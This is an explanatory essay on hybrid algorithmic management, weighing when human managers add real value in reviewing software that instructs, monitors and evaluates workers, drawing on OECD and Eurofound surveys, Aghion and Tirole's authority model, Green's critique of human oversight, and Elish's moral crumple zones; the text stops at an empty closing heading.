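# Keeping human managers in the loop when algorithms help run the workplace

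## What it means for a manager to stay in the loop

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to do all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. Examples include a program that fills next week's rota and a system that scores call-centre staff on their tone of voice. In hybrid management, such software recommends or prepares decisions about workers, while a human manager keeps the final say and still deals with people. Its supporters often speak of keeping the manager "in the loop", a phrase that covers both a manager who weighs every case and one who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day. Much of the debate about hybrid management is over which of the two a firm is likely to get.

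*Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, traces the term "algorithmic management" to a 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues on ride-hailing platforms, where software allocated, coordinated and assessed the work of drivers who had no conventional employer. Firms with ordinary employees have since adopted similar tools, but there the software more often supports managers than replaces them. Algorithmic management includes both simple fixed rules, such as one that flags anyone who clocks in ten minutes late, and machine-learning models that predict who will miss a target.

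### Instruction, monitoring and evaluation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, sorts the tools into three groups. Its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses across these groups.

Instruction tools allocate schedules and activities, assign clients to workers, or explain how to do a task. Riso and colleagues summarise a study by Nilsson and colleagues (2024) of two logistics companies in Sweden where warehouse workers used to get their picking lists from a manager. The workers now get detailed automatic instructions on a handheld device, and most found the change constraining and stressful.

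Monitoring tools record whether workers have finished their tasks, how long they work and how fast. Some track location or signs of fatigue. Others analyse the content or tone of calls and emails, and these alarm trade unions the most.

Evaluation tools set targets, reward good performance, penalise poor performance or rank workers on a leaderboard. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) uses Uber's performance scores for drivers, an early and much-studied case, to show how a company can build managerial authority into software. In a European Commission survey of about 70,000 EU workers, 7% said their shifts could be cancelled automatically because of their ratings.

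Konjen also notes that evaluation tools miss mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions, which are hard to measure. A worker who spends the morning helping a new colleague may look slow in the data, but a manager who saw them helping knows why. Such knowledge about people and circumstances, which is missing from the data the software uses, is called soft information. Managers pick up much of it through relational work, which is the communication, support, coaching, conflict resolution and leadership involved in managing people.

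### Four ways to divide authority

Decision authority is the right to make a decision take effect. Firms can divide it between software and managers in at least four ways. Suppose a warehouse worker's output has been below target for three weeks, and the firm could respond with a formal warning.

| Division of authority | What happens | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The software informs | A dashboard shows the fall in output, and the manager works out what to do | No warning |
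| The software recommends and a human decides | The program proposes a warning, which the manager accepts, changes or rejects | No warning |
| The software decides unless a human overrides | The program schedules a warning for Friday, and the manager can stop it before then | The warning goes out |
| The software decides and a human hears appeals | The program issues the warning, and the worker can ask a manager to look at it again | The warning stands |

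An override is a human decision that differs from what the algorithm recommended. Human review is a broader term for a person examining an algorithm's decision or recommendation, either before it takes effect or on appeal.

Using software that informs or recommends fits the definition of hybrid management if the manager also keeps the relational work. Software that decides unless someone overrides it is a borderline case, because its decisions take effect whenever a busy manager does nothing. It seems fair to call this hybrid management only where a manager sees each decision in time to stop it. An appeals system falls outside the definition, because a human reviews a decision only after it has taken effect, and only if the worker complains. Appeals still involve human review, so evidence about them helps show what human reviewers can do.

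A single firm often mixes these arrangements, for instance by letting a program fill the rota while a manager decides on dismissals. The choice is not always the firm's, because EU law requires human oversight of some of these systems. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe gaps in this requirement in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

### Formal and real authority

The table records who has the right to decide, which may not be who decides in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The gap between the two comes from information. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that they hardly control, and the board may approve whatever the executives bring to it.

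In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. Each can spend effort on finding out. The superior learns the payoffs with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If the superior has learned them, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she has not, she approves the informed subordinate's proposal, because by choosing on her own she might pick something worse. Her expected payoff is

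EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the profit from her favourite project, α is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of her own effort to learn. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. They occur with probability (1 − E)e.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, but their model also applies fairly well when software takes the subordinate's place. The software has already processed the data and nearly always has a proposal ready, so e is close to 1. A manager who knows enough to judge one case in ten for herself really decides only that one. The software decides the other nine, although her name is on them too. Because software has no career to advance, α here measures how well the goal that the employer or vendor built into the program matches what a well-informed manager would choose.

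The formula also shows why a sensible manager might stop looking. Being informed gains her the difference between B and eαB. With e at 1 and α at 0.5, that difference is half of B, which may be worth a good deal of effort. With α at 0.95 it is a twentieth of B, and she has other things to do. So the better the software's proposals are on average, the less reason she has to check any one of them, including the bad ones. (In the model the superior keeps the profit. A salaried middle manager, who gains little from a better decision, has less reason still.)

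Aghion and Tirole show that a superior also loses real authority when she has too many matters to attend to, when decisions are urgent, and when many workers report to her. A firm that buys software so that each manager can handle sixty workers instead of fifteen may therefore be moving real authority to the software, even though its organisation chart stays the same.

The likely result is nominal review, in which a person signs off on the algorithm's output without judging it independently. The manager in the model does this knowingly, because she has nothing better to go on. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

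Soft information, however, can give a manager real as well as formal authority over a particular case. She may know, for example, that the warehouse worker's output fell because he was training two recruits, when the program has no record of this. Even studies of one company give different impressions of how often managers are in this position. Briken and Taylor (2018), quoted in the article *Algorithmic Management*, found that Amazon's "management consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". Cheon and Erickson (2025) did ethnographic research in Amazon's fulfilment centres and, according to a summary by Riso and colleagues, found managers who interpreted the data, corrected for anomalies and brought in their own views of a worker's attitude, which affected what happened to workers.

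### How common the tools are

In 2024 the OECD surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone about these tools. The managers worked at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. Interviewers asked whether the firm provided software for each of the fifteen uses, and whether the manager had personally used it in the past month. The full results are in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025).

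In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool. The average for the four European countries was 79%, ranging from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, with Germany and Spain both at 78%. In Japan, the figure was 40%. American firms also use far more of the tools. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen, while European firms most often had three to five.

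In the four European countries, 69% of firms had instruction tools and 67% had monitoring tools, but only 35% had evaluation tools. Adoption was higher among American firms, at about 90% for each type. Across all six countries, firms were less likely to use software to sanction poor performance (14%) than to reward good performance (23%). TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, highlights one of the starkest gaps: 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

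These rates are high partly because, as the OECD notes, its definition is broad. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses just one of fifteen tools, even if the automation is only partial. The definition also includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, so a digital time clock might qualify. Narrower questions produce much lower rates. In a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 European establishments, 9% used machines or computers to allocate tasks, hours or shifts automatically, and 7% used them to monitor performance or behaviour. Riso and colleagues, who compare the two surveys, attribute the difference to the OECD survey's larger firms and more inclusive question.

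Workers' answers fall between the two. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) counts only programs that monitor performance, allocate tasks or schedule work. In the survey it draws on, 18% of EU workers said that a program monitored their performance to a large or some extent, 16% that one allocated their tasks and 10% that one set their schedule. These lower figures are probably a better guide to who decides, because the 79% covers all European managers who have some such software around them, whether or not they share decisions with it.

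In a Flash Eurobarometer poll for the European Commission, published in October 2026, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap European companies said they used AI or algorithmic management (EUbusiness, *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI*, 2026). The poll counted the two together, so the 42% includes companies that only have a customer-service chatbot. Among the companies that use the tools, 36% monitor performance and productivity with them, and 30% use them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). That would mean roughly 15% of all the companies polled use them to monitor performance.

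In the same poll, some 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. The 90% figure is less encouraging for hybrid management than it looks, because the companies are describing formal authority. A company whose managers approve every recommendation unread could give the same answer.

### What managers report

In the OECD's survey, 60% of managers also said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions. They credited more information, greater speed and, more surprisingly, more autonomy to decide. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, raised by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. A manager can report better decisions and still be unable to follow the software. But someone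 who cannot follow a recommendation is badly placed to judge whether it improved the decision, which is a reason for caution about the 60% figure.

On skills, 32% reported a greater need for social skills such as listening, empathy and conflict resolution, and 60% a greater need for analytical ones. The first figure loosely fits the idea that software takes over the calculation and leaves managers to deal with people. But some managers in the European countries reported needing social skills less than before, and Riso and colleagues note that the survey does not establish why.

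These are all managers' perceptions. Nobody compared the managers' decisions with and without the software, or asked the affected workers whether the decisions had improved. The managers were also judging their own performance, with tools their firms had chosen. Their answers are decent evidence of how the work feels to managers but weak evidence about results.

The dispute over hybrid management is largely about results. People disagree about whether software can do relational work well enough to stand in for a manager, and about how workers respond when software manages them, alone or together with a human. They also disagree about whether overrides make decisions better or worse. This is hard to measure because outcomes are seen only for the choice that was made (the problem of selective labels), so nobody observes how a dismissed worker would have performed. It is also disputed whether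 reviewers use their own judgement or review becomes nominal once the caseload grows, and whether their corrections improve the software over time, perhaps enough that it needs them less. Human managers cost a salary and software gets cheaper, so even an arrangement that works well will last only if firms have a reason to keep paying for it.

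## The case for keeping human managers

Supporters of hybrid management give four reasons for it. Software can take over routine calculation and free managers to deal with people. Managers have soft information that the software lacks. A worker who loses out from a decision should be able to get an explanation from someone who is accountable for it. And people notice mistakes that the software cannot detect. These reasons rest on different premises, and better software would weaken some reasons more than others.

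Suppose a warehouse expects its pickers, the workers who collect items for customers' orders, to collect 100 items an hour. Its software proposes a formal warning for anyone who averages below 80 over a shift. The conveyor that serves one picker's line breaks down for two hours of her eight-hour shift. She collects 600 items in the other six hours, which is exactly on target. The software divides 600 by eight, gets 75 and proposes a warning.

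### Comparative advantage

Mohammad Jarrahi, Mareike Möhlmann and Min Kyung Lee call for a "symbiotic division of labor" in *Algorithmic Management*, a 2023 article in MIT Sloan Management Review. They would give software narrow decisions, such as those in repetitive, high-volume coordination, and leave loosely defined ones to people. At the lower levels of a firm, software would split up and distribute tasks and evaluate the results, while managers supervised, talked to workers and gave them some flexibility. In training, software could deliver a personalised online course, but a human instructor might still have to teach anything that calls for empathy or creative thinking.

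The argument assumes that a manager's job can be separated into calculation and dealing with people, that software is better at the calculation and managers are better with people, and that managers spend the time they save on their workers. In the warehouse, the software has calculated every picker's hourly rate, which might have taken the manager most of a morning, so she has time to walk over and ask what happened.

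Whether she does so depends largely on her employer, who could instead use the saving to give her three times as many pickers to manage. The employer also has to believe that relational work is worth a manager's salary, and researchers have tried to measure its value.

Economists use "comparative advantage" in a stricter sense. Even if software were better at both kinds of work, a firm could still gain by leaving managers the work at which they were least far behind, as long as the software's capacity was scarce. But a firm can usually run another copy of a program cheaply, so using software for conversation takes little capacity away from calculation. In practice, the argument holds only if people are better at relational work, or at least if workers respond better to them.

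One reason to keep human managers is the goodwill they can build with workers. In *Algorithmic management in a work context* (2021), Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues describe how workers view a supervisor's decisions in terms of reciprocity and commitment. For example, a picker who got a Friday off in March may agree to stay late in April. Citing Duggan and colleagues, they write that such a relationship is almost impossible to develop with an algorithmic manager. However, human managers can also be tiring to deal with. According to Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*, workers had less guessing and emotional management to do with an automated manager than with their human ones, if it was designed to communicate clearly.

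### Soft information

The manager in the warehouse heard the conveyor stop and saw the picker waiting beside it. According to the argument from soft information, such facts should change the decision. The argument requires only that she know these facts or be able to learn them by asking, even if she is worse than the software at everything else.

Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee give the example of Microsoft's "productivity scores", which showed managers how often employees sent emails and attended video meetings. The scores measured quantity, so a manager had to judge the quality of the work and whether two people's jobs were similar enough to compare their scores.

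The division of labour in the previous argument could leave managers with less soft information. Jarrahi and colleagues point out that managers acquire tacit knowledge, the practical kind that is hard to write down, by making decisions and learning from trial and error. If software makes those decisions, managers lose the practice. Jarrahi and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues (2021) of recruiters who used AI-based hiring software. The software helped the recruiters find new pools of talent but gave them too little control over its criteria. Sometimes they merely accepted good recommendations and missed the chance to develop their own strategies. Similarly, a manager who has never planned a shift by hand may not know that the line beside the loading door always runs slowly in winter. To keep managers well informed, a firm might have to leave them some of the routine work that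 software could do faster.

The manager also has to be around before the flag appears. Delfanti (2021), cited in *Algorithmic Management*, found that warehouse managers encouraged and disciplined workers when algorithms prompted them to. A manager who visits the line only when prompted will probably arrive after the conveyor is running again, and will have to take the picker's word for what happened.

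### Accountability

Lindsey Cameron, a Wharton School professor who studies ride-hail drivers, asked "How do you reason with an algorithm?" in a 2024 interview in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, which Knowledge at Wharton republished. A worker who receives a warning can ask why and dispute the answer, but this is of little use unless someone can explain the decision, change it if the worker is right, and face some consequence if it was bad.

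Software can explain its outputs in a limited sense. Jarrahi and colleagues describe techniques for making machine-learning models easier to understand, including "local" explanations of why a model produced one particular output. For the picker, the explanation would be that she averaged 75 and the limit is 80. That explains why the program proposed a warning, but it does not justify giving her one. To justify it, someone would have to defend the limit of 80 and the decision to count the stoppage as working time, both of which were choices people made. Jarrahi and colleagues note that algorithms have no purposes of their own, so someone has to define their objectives. They also regard letting an algorithm's suggestions take effect automatically as an organisational choice.

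The argument assumes that employers owe workers reasons, that a program cannot answer for those reasons, and that whoever does answer for them could have decided otherwise. The last premise requires managers to have real authority. If the picker's manager signs every warning without reading it, she cannot defend the picker's warning, and blaming her does the picker little good. Buying the software from a supplier can make the problem worse. Jarrahi and colleagues note that it restricts managers' ability to adjust the algorithm and keeps them from understanding how it works.

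It is less obvious that the answerable person has to be a manager, because a court can hold the company liable for a decision however the company reached it. But a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to undo a warning that resulted from a two-hour conveyor fault. Someone on site who can withdraw the warning that afternoon would help the picker more.

### Correction

If the manager only cancels this warning, the faulty calculation stays in place. Eleven other pickers on the line may have the same flag, and the next breakdown will produce a dozen more. The argument from correction is that a manager who notices the pattern can get someone to take stoppages out of the calculation. That changes the rule for all the pickers, while soft information improves the decision about one of them.

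Software can check for the errors that its designers expected. As Tech Policy Press describes, engineers write tests for predictable situations, but workplaces vary more than anyone can predict, and any data system can contain mislabelled or misinterpreted data. Platform workers who appeal against the resulting errors are often unsuccessful. In the warehouse, the software's records look correct because the picker did collect 600 items in an eight-hour shift.

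Amazon once built a program to rank job applicants, using résumés sent to the company over ten years as training data. The résumés reflected a mostly male industry, and the program did not rank applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Jarrahi and colleagues recount that Amazon discovered this and scrapped the program. The rankings may have looked sensible compared with past applications, so someone had to check them against a standard that was not in the data. That person could have been a developer or an outside auditor rather than a line manager.

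The need to correct errors is a reason to keep human managers in particular only if they notice errors that others would miss and have the time and power to act on them. Their changes must also do more good than harm, which experiments on overrides have tested.

### Where to put the person

Cameron estimates that a ride-hail driver may complete a dozen rides in a shift but have more than a hundred interactions with the algorithm. No company could afford to assign a manager to each interaction, so supporters of human involvement have to choose which decisions need a person.

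In *Algorithmic Management: The Tin Man of the Gig Economy* (2022), Henry Jackson III proposes a hybrid model for gig platforms in which people intervene at key points in the algorithm to make up for its deficiencies. The Tin Man in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* knows that having no heart limits him, and Jackson wants companies that profit from algorithmic management to be equally aware of its limits. He also gives a commercial reason, warning that if platforms keep ignoring their workers' frustrations, the tension will lead to policies or protests that disrupt the business.

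On a gig platform with no line managers, Jackson's model would mean hiring people to do work that the company had given to software. In the warehouse, the model might include two human checks. Before the software proposes a warning, someone would confirm that a low figure reflects the picker's work and not a fault. The manager would then decide whether to issue the warning. The picker would have two chances to avoid it without having to complain.

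Cameron wants a human in the loop and opposes "hard and fast evaluation limits", such as a quota below which an algorithm can fire a worker. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Cameron also calls for an appeals process. An appeal can reverse a bad decision, but only for workers who know they can appeal and feel secure enough to do it. An agency worker on a weekly contract may say nothing. Cameron partly addresses this by advising companies to consider how the system could harm the most marginalised person and to design around that case.

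This position does not depend on workers disliking algorithmic management. Cameron finds that most people in app-based work enjoy it, or at least think it better than their alternatives. Drivers decline rides or switch the app on and off to try to get better results, and these small choices give them a sense of control. Cameron calls such work a "good bad job" because its appeal hides structural problems. If that is right, workers' satisfaction does not prove that a company's system treats them fairly.

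### Evidence from food delivery and hospitality

Food delivery is a good test of these arguments because platforms that relied heavily on algorithms have increasingly added human oversight. Cui, Tan and Shi (2024), in *Fostering humanistic algorithmic management*, studied a food delivery platform during the COVID-19 pandemic. They treat complementarity between people and algorithms as a process that has to be put into practice, which implies that having both is not enough. Soft information and correction should have been especially valuable during the pandemic, because lockdowns and closed buildings could change a courier's work faster than past data would reflect.

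One case can show that people and algorithms are able to complement each other, and can help trace how, but it cannot establish how often this happens elsewhere. It also cannot isolate what the managers contributed, which would require a comparison with similar couriers managed by software alone. An arrangement that worked during the pandemic might not have lasted, because an emergency may make a company more considerate than usual.

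Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing the Bosses*, examined Meituan, China's leading food delivery platform. Human managers there made up for the algorithm's opacity and inflexibility, which fits the arguments from accountability and soft information fairly well. The algorithm reduced bias in human control and allowed efficient real-time decisions. But these benefits depended on the balance of power and on how rigid the algorithm was. Some workers could benefit more than others, and in bad conditions the two forms of control stopped complementing each other. This could happen because a manager who can make exceptions can also make them for favourites.

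Ele.me, another Chinese delivery platform, is a less encouraging example. Chuang (2020), commenting on a Chinese magazine investigation, describes how a single spell of bad weather could overwhelm the algorithms, so that people had to intervene. An Ele.me supervisor admitted that the interventions were meant to make conditions harder for the couriers. This is a serious problem for all four arguments if they are meant to protect workers. They suggest that a manager can improve on the software, but a manager under pressure to get meals delivered may use the same knowledge and authority to push couriers harder.

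The University of Surrey's *Can Artificial Intelligence manage humans without dehumanising them?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 30 hospitality professionals and developers and analysed 61 systems. They concluded that the managers who interpret, adapt or challenge the software's output determine whether a workplace becomes more empowering or more oppressive.

### If the software improves

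Better data would weaken the argument from soft information most. If the warehouse connects the conveyor's fault log to the performance software, the program can divide 600 by six, get 100 and propose nothing. The Surrey researchers suggest dashboards that show team collaboration as well as individual productivity, which would record some of the help workers give each other. Part of the argument would still hold, because workers tell a manager they trust about things they would never want in a database, such as a miscarriage or a drinking problem. A firm could collect such facts only through surveillance that most people would find intolerable.

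The fault log would make little difference to the argument from comparative advantage. But if a program had the social skill to coach workers, reassure them and settle their disputes as well as a manager, and for much less money, the main reason for this division of labour would be gone. Its supporters could still appeal to goodwill, arguing that workers return favours to a person that they would not return to a program, however well it talked.

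The need to correct errors would be a weaker argument for human managers, but it would still count. Connecting the log removes one error, and other programs could search for similar ones. But more data about picking speeds will not settle how much risk to pickers' backs the firm should accept for faster work. Capable software might flag that question, but people would still have to decide what to do about it. Those people might be auditors, union representatives or the pickers themselves, so this is a stronger case for a human check than for a human manager.

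The argument from accountability would hold even if the software had every relevant fact and perfect social skills, because a program cannot be fired or made to pay compensation for a wrongful warning. Somebody must have the power to withdraw the warning and must answer for leaving it in place. This does not require one manager for every fifteen pickers, and it does not justify keeping a manager who signs whatever the software proposes.

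## Two cases against relying on human managers

Two camps of critics want very different workplaces, but both doubt that a manager's review does much good in hybrid management. Some think the software would decide faster and more consistently without human managers. Others think managers are too weak to restrain the software, and that their approval only makes a bad system look acceptable.

### Managers as a bottleneck

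Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argues for speed in his book *No One Works Here* (2026). In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an August 2026 excerpt, he predicts that companies are most likely to fall behind if they insist on a human in the loop "for decisions that a machine could have made yesterday".

Cheek says companies built hierarchies because one person could not manage a thousand, and added middle managers to pass information along because they had no computer networks. He calls the result "structural debt", after the technical debt that programmers build up in old code. People still pass data up the chain of command, summarise it, put it on slides and debate it, and the market has moved by the time a decision comes back down.

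Cheek's favourite example is automatic emergency braking, which can respond to a car stopping two vehicles ahead before the driver has noticed anything. If the driver had to approve the braking, the system would be useless. He contrasts this with the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which officers propose giving a computer control of nuclear missiles because human crews hesitated to launch them. He finds that idea terrifying. But he thinks hesitation "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck" in the decisions most companies are making, which are about prices, supply routes and customer queries.

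Suppose a lorry arrives at a warehouse 40 minutes early and the software recommends moving six pickers to the loading bay. If a manager must approve the move but is in a meeting, the lorry has to wait. A rival that lets its software move people directly avoids such delays, and the saving over a year could be considerable.

Cheek would still keep people for situations that need distinctively human abilities and where handing over to AI could do harm even with safeguards. He also admits that companies face a "reliability tax" at first, because checking an AI agent's work takes longer than doing the work. In his view, the winners get through this stage and reach "trust-based autonomy", where they need to check less.

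### Bias and inconsistency

Even if human review took no time, it could make decisions worse. Two pickers who both average 75 items an hour for the same reason should be treated the same, but a manager with discretion may spare one of them a warning because she likes him. Software that applies one rule to everybody at least prevents this kind of favouritism.

Some evidence comes from American courts, where judges in many places see a program's estimate of a defendant's risk before deciding whether to hold that person until trial. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) brings together studies from several jurisdictions. Judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores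 worsened racial disparities in detention.

Unlike managers, judges may fear the headlines if someone they release commits a crime. But managers can have lopsided incentives too. A manager who cancels a warning may have to explain why to her boss, but she usually doesn't have to explain letting one stand.

Whether review reduces mistakes depends partly on how many the software makes. Suppose it proposes 100 warnings, of which five are wrong. The manager cancels three of those five, but she also cancels six of the 95 sound ones. She has corrected three mistakes and made six. More generally, let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that she corrects, and f the share of sound ones that she spoils. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

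pc > (1 − p)f

The better the software, the harder this condition is to meet. If only one proposal in 100 is wrong, even a manager who catches every mistake must spoil fewer than one in 99 of the sound proposals to improve on the software, which is a demanding standard for someone reviewing warnings between meetings.

### What hybrid management can concede

Supporters of hybrid management can accept much of Cheek's argument without giving up their own. A warning about last week's output can wait a few hours, unlike a decision to brake a car. Cheek's business examples are about prices, routes and customers, and his exception for harmful decisions could easily cover dismissals. A firm might therefore let the program send pickers to the loading bay but keep a manager in charge of warnings.

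Trust-based autonomy is also hard to reach in decisions about people, because the software's mistakes can stay hidden. Failed emergency braking causes a crash, but when software gets a good picker dismissed, the firm never sees how that picker would have performed, a problem known as selective labels. The firm could then believe that its software had earned its trust when the firm had merely stopped looking for mistakes.

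Consistency is only as good as the rule being applied. Software that counts conveyor stoppages as working time treats every picker on the line the same, but unfairly. Green notes that many algorithms used by governments have had high error rates or been biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes. The inequality above also counts all mistakes as equally serious. If an undeserved warning does three times as much harm as wrongly letting someone off, the manager who corrected three mistakes and made six has still done more good than harm.

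Firms can restrain managers' favouritism by requiring written reasons or a second signature for overrides, and by checking who benefits from the overrides. Some public agencies already require both the reasons and the signature. But these safeguards take time, which is Cheek's complaint, and they make overriding the software more trouble than agreeing with it. A firm that wanted to prevent bias could therefore end up with managers who review the software's decisions in name only.

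An old conflict between rules and discretion underlies this. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, describes how officials are supposed to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances. He suggests sorting decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The table applies his scheme to a warehouse, with examples added.

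| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy software** | Software decides, mostly or entirely: the order in which a picker collects items | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps: whether to warn a picker whose output has fallen |
| **Untrustworthy software** | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps: hours worked, when the time clock is unreliable | People decide alone: dismissal, where the program claims to measure attitude |

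Cheek and Green come fairly close to agreeing about the picking order. Green thinks too much human involvement in such a decision could make it worse. They disagree about warnings and dismissals, which Green would leave to people unless there was evidence that the software helped them.

### Review as a cover for bad software

Green mainly criticises rules that permit an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds that most of the research contradicts this.

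An organisation can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Letting that person override the algorithm gives them a larger role, but people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Some policies ask for meaningful involvement without defining it, though they suggest that reviewers need the authority to disagree, an understanding of the algorithm and independence from its advice. Most judges already have the authority. In some experiments, explanations meant to improve understanding have made people trust wrong recommendations more. Independence is hard to achieve because automation bias persists even after training.

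Green traces part of the difficulty to what the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Organisations adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Staff who cannot see how the software made a prediction can find it harder to judge that prediction than to make their own.

Reviewers can also face contradictory demands. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The scores could inform certain aspects of a sentence but not determine them. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that may never change a sentence is pointless, because scores can improve sentencing only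 by changing some sentences. A manager whose employer tells her to use performance scores but not rely on them is in much the same position.

Green argues that requiring people to oversee algorithms when they cannot do it is harmful, because it lets organisations adopt software that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. For example, Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When the public raised concerns, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

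This objection would hold even if reviewers were better. Suppose a manager catches every error in the pickers' warnings, but the target of 100 items an hour is injuring their backs. Her work leaves the target in place and makes the system easier to defend. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that algorithmic management in Europe often makes work more intense despite human oversight. This does not show that oversight made the work more intense, but it fits Green's point that checking individual decisions may leave the most harmful parts of a system unchanged.

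Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with experiments showing that people can oversee it, and then to get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. He does not want to remove human oversight. His evidence comes largely from governments. A private company has no voters to ask, and the nearest equivalent is its workers.

### The moral crumple zone

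A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters and the designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

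In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where they mainly watched the automation. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was starting to replace the sensors, but news reports focused on the pilots.

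Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but argues that they got far more of the blame than their share of the control justified. Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses on six known occasions, and the blame fell on the manufacturer's software. The technicians could not see the fault, and months of investigation had already implicated the company by the time the story became public. Elish expects crumple zones to form most easily just after a highly publicised accident.

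Green describes a closer parallel to a manager's position. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the program was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

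Elish writes about accidents and public blame rather than employment law, so applying the idea to managers takes some guesswork. A routine warning makes no headlines, but a dismissal that reaches a tribunal might, and the manager's name would be on the dismissal. The people who set the limit of 80 items an hour, or wrote the software, might never have to appear. This is a problem for the argument from accountability, which works only if the manager has real authority.

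### Bargaining over the design

Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to have influence before the software makes any decisions. They recommend that employers assess the risks to equality, health and safety, workers' autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and while using it. Workers should have a right to independent human review, and employers should have to suspend harmful systems. Employers would remain responsible for software they bought. Unions would bargain over a system's introduction and design, because hearing about it shortly before installation gives workers no real influence. Aloisi and De Stefano hope that the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act will adopt rules of this kind.

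The legal scholar Adams-Prassl describes humans "before the loop", who help shape a system, humans "after the loop", who hear challenges to its decisions, and humans "above the loop", who regularly review its overall effects. A manager who approves warnings does none of these jobs.

A human manager also represents the employer. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* (2026) criticises California's rules on automated decisions for letting a reviewer from the same hierarchy that deployed a system hear appeals against it. By the time a worker appeals, people have already made the most important choices, such as what data to use and what the system should aim for. Some systems never produce a decision to appeal against, because they measure workers continuously and their effects build up gradually.

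The Roosevelt paper proposes joint committees of unions and management with the right to see documents and investigate independently. Employers would give them quarterly data on what a system does, as well as the results of appeals. Before the software went live in the warehouse, a committee could ask what counts as working time, and a picker on the committee would probably bring up the conveyor.

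This proposal has wide support among labour lawyers. De Stefano and Taes (2023), in *Algorithmic management and collective bargaining*, consider bargaining the most suitable way to regulate these systems. Atkinson and Collins favour it because it can prevent violations of workers' rights, whereas litigation comes after the harm. European unions have also started to win agreements on such systems, and WageIndicator's *Guide on algorithmic management* (2025) describes a union manual that documents a growing number of them. An OECD experiment in three German firms found that consulting workers preserved productivity gains while improving jobs.

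A weakness of collective bargaining is that many workers have no union. In the United States, even unionised workers may lack the right to bargain about algorithms, because federal labour law does not clearly require employers to negotiate over them. An agreement also cannot anticipate every problem, such as a broken conveyor, and a union might give up a fairer performance formula for a pay rise.

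### What a manager can still add

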